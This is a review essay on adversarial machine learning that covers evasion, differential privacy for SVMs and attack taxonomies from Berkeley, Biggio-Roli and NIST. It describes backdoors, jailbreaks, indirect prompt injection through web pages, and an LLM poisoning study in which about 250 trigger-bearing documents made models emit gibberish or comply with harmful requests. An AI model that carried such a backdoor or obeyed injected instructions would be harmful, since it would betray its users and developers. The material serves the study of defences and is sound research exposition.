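Theorists call a search efficient if the number of queries grows no faster than some power of the number of features. Even when the classifier is linear, near-optimal evasion takes at least as many queries as there are features. A spam filter may have hundreds of thousands of features, and few spammers could send that many test messages unnoticed, so even an efficient search may be impractical for them.

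But real attackers can stop at the first input whose cost is low enough, even if it isn't near-optimal. The Hotmail filters had almost 290,000 features, and an attacker who used only 1,000 words still got past them. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest asking how far an attacker can reduce the cost with a fixed number of queries.

The Euclidean example undercuts the paper's earlier claim that high minimum query counts provide "significant evidence of effective security". A high count protects the defender only if evasions well above the minimal cost are useless to the attacker. Coming within 10% of the minimal cost takes more than 10³⁷⁹ queries, but for an attacker who would accept ten times the minimal cost, the same formula gives a lower bound of only about 150. At about 32 times the minimal cost, the ordinary corner search works.

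### Defences against evasion

The paper mentions a few possible defences. Dalvi and colleagues worked out how an attacker would best modify their inputs and adjusted the classifier to detect the changes. Biggio and colleagues combined several classifiers trained on random subsets of the data or features. In spam-filtering experiments, the combination was no more accurate than a single classifier in normal use but performed much better under attack. A defender might also recognise test queries and give misleading answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that "no proven defense against evasion has thus far been proposed".

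Certified defences now offer proofs against attackers who can make only small changes. They guarantee that no change to a given input below a stated size, usually measured as an ℓp distance, will alter the classifier's decision. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to get such a guarantee for neural networks. Verification uses a solver to check every allowed change to the input, which takes more computation as the network grows. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. The third way is to build the network so that its output can't change faster than a known rate, which gives a guarantee that holds with certainty and takes little computation. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), which Rubinstein co-wrote, points out that the certified decision may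 still be wrong and that these guarantees are unlikely to cover changes such as rotating an image.

### Differential privacy

An attacker may also want to learn about the training data instead of getting something past the classifier. Huang and colleagues consider an owner who wants to publish something computed from a database, such as an average or a trained classifier, without revealing individual records. As their standard they use differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours D₁ and D₂ and every possible output t,

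log( Pr[M(D₁) = t] / Pr[M(D₂) = t] ) ≤ ε

This ε is unrelated to the ε in the evasion problem. At ε = 0.1, changing one record makes any given output at most about 10.5% more likely, so someone who sees the output can learn very little about that record. The probabilities come from random choices within M. A procedure without randomness could meet the definition only if its output did not depend on the data.

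The usual method is to add noise. Suppose the database holds n numbers between 0 and 1, and the owner wants to publish their average. Changing one number moves the average by at most 1/n, which is the *sensitivity* of the average. The owner adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−|z|/λ). Shifting this density by 1/n changes its value at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/(nλ)), so a noise scale of λ = 1/(nε) meets the definition. For 1,000 numbers and ε = 0.1, λ is 0.01, which is also the average size of the error. A larger database needs less noise because each record has less effect on the average.

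### Private support vector machines

Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2009), in *Learning in a Large Function Space*, applied this method to the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the training examples. Training finds the weights w that minimise

½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The first term favours small weights, the second penalises errors on the n training examples, and C sets the balance between them.

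The amount of noise needed depends on how far one record can move the weights. Each record has only a 1/n share in the second term, and the first term keeps the minimum from shifting far when that share changes. The group proved that replacing one record changes the weights by a total of at most 4LCκ√F/n, where F is the number of features, κ is the greatest length of a feature vector, and L here is the steepest slope of the loss. Adding Laplace noise of scale 4LCκ√F/(εn) to every weight therefore makes the published classifier ε-differentially private.

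With 100 features, ε = 0.1, and L, C and κ all equal to 1, the noise scale is 0.04 for 10,000 records and 0.4 for 1,000. With the SVM's usual loss function, the weights in this example have a root-mean-square size of at most 0.14, so with 1,000 records the noise would be much larger than the weights.

Many SVMs use a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, to draw curved boundaries. The common radial basis function kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, so there is no finite list of weights to add noise to. Such an SVM is normally stored as a set of training examples, the support vectors, with a coefficient for each, so publishing it would reveal those examples in full. Rubinstein and colleagues instead approximate the kernel with a finite number of randomly chosen features, train a linear SVM on them and add noise to its weights. The owner can also publish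 the random features, since they don't depend on the data.

Chaudhuri and colleagues instead add a random term to the quantity that training minimises. This shifts the trained weights slightly in a random direction and, under certain conditions, also gives differential privacy.

### The attacker who knows all records but one

Huang and colleagues test the definition against an extreme attacker, who has unlimited computing power and knows the procedure M and every record except the last. The attacker simulates M with each possible value of the missing record to calculate the probability of each output. The attacker then queries the real M repeatedly, estimates how often each output occurs, and picks the value whose simulated probabilities best match those frequencies.

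According to Huang and colleagues, this attack will probably fail if ε is small enough and the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of records. The same holds for a causative attacker who can choose the other n − 1 records, because the definition covers every pair of neighbouring databases.

The condition on ε is important because noise averages out over repeated queries. Suppose the missing number in the earlier example is either 0 or 1, and M draws fresh noise for every query. At ε = 0.1, the average of 4,000 answers identifies the number about 99% of the time. This holds for a database of any size, since the noise and the effect of one record shrink together. A query limit based only on the number of records therefore isn't enough, because 4,000 queries is very few for a database of a million records. An owner can avoid this problem by publishing an SVM's noisy weights once.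 The noise then never changes, so repeated queries to the classifier reveal nothing more about the records.

### Accuracy and the uses of randomness

Adding more noise increases privacy but makes the classifier less accurate. Rubinstein and colleagues measure accuracy by how closely the private SVM's scores match the ordinary SVM's on every possible input. In the example with 100 features and ε = 0.1, their theorems guarantee that all scores are within 0.1 of the originals, with 95% probability, if the database has about 580,000 records. The proof requires that many records, but fewer may be enough in practice.

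Better methods could reduce that number but not remove the conflict between privacy and accuracy. If changing one record noticeably changes the ordinary SVM, any accurate copy must change too, which reveals something about the record. Rubinstein and colleagues proved that no method can provide both privacy and accuracy beyond certain levels. Dinur and Nissim had found a similar limit for databases of zeros and ones where users can request sums over subsets of records they choose. If the noise in the answers is much smaller than √n, an attacker can reconstruct almost the whole database.

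Huang and colleagues suspected that randomness could also help against attacks on integrity and availability, but they knew of few positive results. A randomized classifier could mislead the multi-line search, which relies on the classifier always giving the same answer to the same query. But an attacker can repeat queries to average out the randomness, as in the privacy attack, and nobody had shown that randomized classifiers necessarily take more queries to evade.

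Cullen and colleagues credit Lecuyer and colleagues with using differential privacy in 2019 to derive guarantees for randomized smoothing. In this argument, the features of an input play the role of the records in a database. With enough noise, a small change to the input barely affects the probability of each class. If one class is far enough ahead, no such change can make another class overtake it.

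## How later work used and changed the classification

By 2011, researchers had been publishing attacks on learning systems for at least seven years, so it would be an overstatement to call Huang and colleagues' paper the field's founding reference. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the subject, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field's beginning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to a spam email could fool a linear filter. They credit the categories of attack to the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues, which they call "famous".

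Biggio and Roli were arguing against the many papers on neural networks that dated the field's start to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could make a network misread an image. Biggio had a stake in the earlier date because he had published several attacks before 2014, three of them with Nelson. But the record of meetings also supports it. The NIPS conference held a workshop on learning in adversarial environments in 2007, and AISec held its tenth meeting in 2017.

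The 2011 paper's own contributions were to add privacy to the classification and to collect the Berkeley studies. Four of its five authors, all except Ling Huang, later reused its title for a book with Cambridge University Press.

### Poisoning, evasion and the wrong answer

Biggio and Roli build on the three axes, which they describe as a popular taxonomy, and note that most people now call causative attacks "poisoning" and exploratory attacks "evasion". The new names are easier to understand, but "evasion" covers less than "exploratory" did. For example, querying a classifier to learn about its training data is an exploratory attack but not evasion.

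They also add an axis, *error specificity*, which is whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. This hardly matters for a spam filter, which has only two classes. An image classifier with 1,000 classes can be wrong about an image in 999 ways, and making a car's classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign is a different task from making it label the sign as anything but a stop sign.

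Some neural network researchers used "targeted" for attacks that seek a particular wrong answer. An attack that tries to get one chosen photograph misclassified under any wrong label is targeted in the Berkeley sense, because it aims at a specific photograph, but untargeted in the other sense, because it doesn't aim for a specific label. Biggio and Roli note the conflict and keep the older Berkeley meaning.

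Biggio and Roli's other main change is to classify attackers by what they know. They list four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all four is "white-box", one who knows some is "gray-box", and one who can only send queries is "black-box". Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge. For example, a person who attacks an animal classifier knows that it was trained on pictures of animals.

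### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a longer classification, which it intends as a common vocabulary. The March 2025 edition is by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*. It describes the SpamBayes study and Antidote, but its bibliography includes neither the 2006 paper nor the 2011 one. For earlier classifications it cites Biggio and Roli and a 2018 paper by Suciu and colleagues, so the Berkeley scheme reaches NIST's readers second-hand. (Some details have changed on the way. RONI, the defence that rejects emails with a negative impact, appears as "Region of Non-Interest".)

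Vassilev and colleagues keep availability, integrity and privacy as the attacker's possible objectives. In place of the influence axis, they record the stage of learning at which the attack happens and which of six capabilities the attacker has:

- control of some training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the inputs to the finished model
- control of the source code
- access to the model through queries
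- control, or lack of control, over the labels of the training examples

NIST's list of attacker capabilities covers attacks that the older influence axis missed. Developers now often start from a model that somebody else trained, and a malicious supplier can plant a fault directly in its parameters. This attack doesn't touch the developer's training data, so it isn't causative as Huang and colleagues define the term, but it clearly isn't exploratory either. NIST also treats control over labels as a separate capability, which distinguishes *clean-label* poisoning, where the attacker writes the training examples but someone else labels them. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes was of this kind, since the victim correctly labelled the emails as spam.

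Specificity is no longer a separate axis, which loses a useful distinction. Vassilev and colleagues generally associate availability with poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, and integrity with poisoning that affects a few chosen inputs. The focused attack on SpamBayes makes the filter block a single legitimate email. Huang and colleagues would call this a targeted attack on availability, but under NIST's definitions it looks like a violation of integrity, because the filter makes exactly the error the attacker wants. The meaning of "integrity" has therefore widened from harmful inputs getting through to almost any error that serves the attacker.

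For generative AI, which produces text or images instead of labels, NIST adds a fourth objective, *misuse*, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. The usual example is a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a chatbot answer a request it should refuse. Under the old scheme, a jailbreak is arguably an exploratory attack on integrity, since a harmful request has passed as harmless. But the scheme is hard to apply here because it covers only wrong predictions, while the chatbot's answer may be accurate and the people it harms may have no connection with the system.

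### Attacks that came later

#### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from poisoned data and follows only when the input contains a trigger. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a class the researchers had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

The red herring attack of 2006 is a counterexample to the claim by Vassilev and colleagues that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. It works like a backdoor whose trigger is the absence of the planted feature. Nelson's attack with harmless emails resembles a backdoor even more closely, because the spammer's usual headers serve as the trigger. In the 2011 paper's game, a causative attacker can tamper with both training and test data, so the game can represent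 a backdoor without any change.

Backdoor attacks are harder to classify by specificity, which ranges from targeted to indiscriminate depending on how many inputs are at risk. A backdoor attack seems indiscriminate because the attacker can put the trigger on any input, but it also seems targeted because every input without the trigger is safe. The attacker can decide after training how many inputs to put at risk.

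#### Energy-latency attacks

Some inputs make a neural network do far more computation than usual. An attacker who finds them can slow the system down or run up its electricity bill just by sending queries. These energy-latency attacks, or sponge attacks, belong in the classification's category of exploratory attacks on availability, for which the Berkeley group had given only hypothetical examples.

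The example of the slow image filter came close to this attack, but the group did not foresee that attackers would design individual inputs to be slow to process. The attack is a denial of service under the group's 2010 definition, but it need not cause any errors, which the 2011 definition requires. The game cannot score the attack, because scores depend on comparing predictions with labels and not on how long the predictions take.

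#### Membership inference and other privacy attacks

In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. Membership alone can be sensitive. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, for example, learning that a person's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. Training reduces a model's loss on its training examples, so a simple attack by Yeom and colleagues computes the loss on the record and guesses that it was in the training set if the loss is below the average for training examples.

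Membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a given record was used to train a model, fits the 2011 scheme well as an exploratory, targeted attack on privacy. Homer and colleagues had done something similar with published genetic statistics in 2008. Later researchers also defined a game for privacy attacks, which Huang and colleagues had not done. In this game, the attacker queries the trained model and wins by correctly saying whether the record was used in training.

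Another group of attacks reveals facts about the whole training set, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute. These would be indiscriminate attacks on privacy, a combination the 2011 paper doesn't discuss. Chaudhari and colleagues made such an attack more effective by first poisoning the training data, which makes it an example of a causative attack on privacy.

Model extraction fits the classification less well. The attacker uses queries to copy the model, perhaps to avoid paying for it. This counts as a privacy attack under the broad definition because the model is confidential information. But differential privacy, the 2011 paper's formal standard, protects only the training records, so it gives no guarantee against copying the model.

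#### Prompt injection

A large language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into that stream. In the indirect form, the attacker hides them in a web page or document, and the model reads them while doing a task for someone else. This form is harder to fit into the 2011 classification than direct injection.

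The attack does not involve training, so it is exploratory. It can cause a failure to answer, a misleading answer or a leak of the user's private information, so a single technique can violate availability, integrity or privacy. The axes allow for this because they classify attacks by effect, not technique.

Huang and colleagues assume that outsiders cannot alter benign inputs. This assumption fails under indirect prompt injection, where the attacker's text becomes part of the input when a legitimate user makes a legitimate request. Exploratory attacks on availability then become a practical concern, because an outsider can spoil other people's requests directly. The game also requires a correct label for each input, but many tasks given to a language model have no single correct answer.

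### Changing terms

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) uses a changed version of the classification's vocabulary. It describes a tool that ranks the attacks a system's owner should worry about, based on the owner's answers to a series of questions. It keeps the terms "causative" and "exploratory", but its causative attacks include tampering with the model itself, and it uses "selective" for what the Berkeley group called "targeted".

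*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) divides attacks into "exploratory" and "exploitative", following a 2024 article by Koball and colleagues. Exploratory attacks are passive and extract information, while exploitative attacks are active and disrupt the system. Evasion is exploitative under this division, though it was a standard example of an exploratory attack in 2011.

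| | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Causative | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Training-time | Deployment-time | Deployment-time |
| Shapira and colleagues | Causative | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Appel | Exploitative | Exploitative | Exploratory |

Appel's usage resembles the narrower of the two descriptions in the 2011 paper, in which exploratory attackers probe a system to discover information. In that sense, "exploratory" describes what the attacker wants, so the division largely repeats the one between privacy and the other two violations. Defenders can no longer use it to decide whether to protect the training data or the finished model, which was the purpose of the influence axis. Appel also uses "targeted" for attacks meant to produce a specific action, which is close to the meaning Biggio and Roli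 tried to avoid.

### Percentages and numbers of poisoned documents

The SpamBayes study measured its attacks as a share of the training set, with 1% as the best-known case. Researchers who poisoned language models did the same. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of the data used in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a large collection of text. If an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text.

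Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as many tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained three models for each setup, 72 in total.

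Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

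The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked on every size of model and raised perplexity by more than 200. In the graphs that Anthropic published, the smallest model ended with a rise of about 240 and the others with 400 or more. With 500 documents, the results for all four sizes largely overlapped.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. At Zhang and colleagues' rate of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

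The team found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also further trained a finished chatbot to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data.

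In SpamBayes, the number of poisoned emails can matter more than their percentage of the training data. Suppose a word appears in no genuine email and an attacker puts it in ten spam messages. With a prior strength of 0.45, the word's spam score is 0.98, whether the filter has trained on ten thousand other emails or ten million. Clean emails counteract the poisoned ones only if they contain the same word, and a well-chosen trigger appears in none of them. The amount of clean mail did matter for the dictionary attack, because that attack used words that already appeared in people's real email.

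A percentage is the right measure for the sphere-shaped detector of 2006, because the number of points the attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of clean ones. A neural network is more complicated than this detector. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text they are trained on. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, so the number of poisoned examples isn't the only thing that matters.

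The results are limited because thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Anthropic considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. It also notes that a backdoor must survive the training that follows pretraining.

Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training set, not producing enough of it. Someone who can get one web page included could make that page longer. The number of documents is therefore an imperfect measure of effort, just as the number of emails was for the dictionary attack, whose messages were enormous. Some publishers distribute training sets as lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to get text in by buying lapsed domains on such a list and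 replacing their contents. A publisher can prevent this by including a cryptographic fingerprint of each page, which lets users detect changes.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out but list three real cases. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours, after users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. Someone also submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files, and caused it to misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from new data after their release, the situation that had worried the Berkeley group.

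The Gmail campaign was a causative attack on integrity, unlike the availability attacks on SpamBayes that Huang and colleagues describe. It shows that spammers do try to poison filters to get their own mail through, although NIST's account doesn't cover how well the campaign worked.

There is more evidence of evasion, but its quality is mixed. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. These were attempts, not successes, and many look like ordinary impersonation, which might also fool a human clerk. Several other well-known cases, including attacks on the security companies Cylance and Proofpoint, were demonstrations by researchers.

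A better example comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, who examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found that 100 of them (about 2%) had been altered to evade the detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none appeared to have used the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Those methods now often need fewer than 1,000 queries, but blurring a logo is still easier. The sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so it can't show how many evasions fooled the detector completely.

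Appel takes the opposite view, that attacks on learning systems are much more common than practitioners realise. Appel's source is a 2020 Microsoft blog post, which is thin support for a claim about frequency. But there is good reason to think victims would miss many attacks. Boenisch and colleagues found that nearly two thirds of the practitioners they interviewed rated security as important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned, which included poisoning and evasion.
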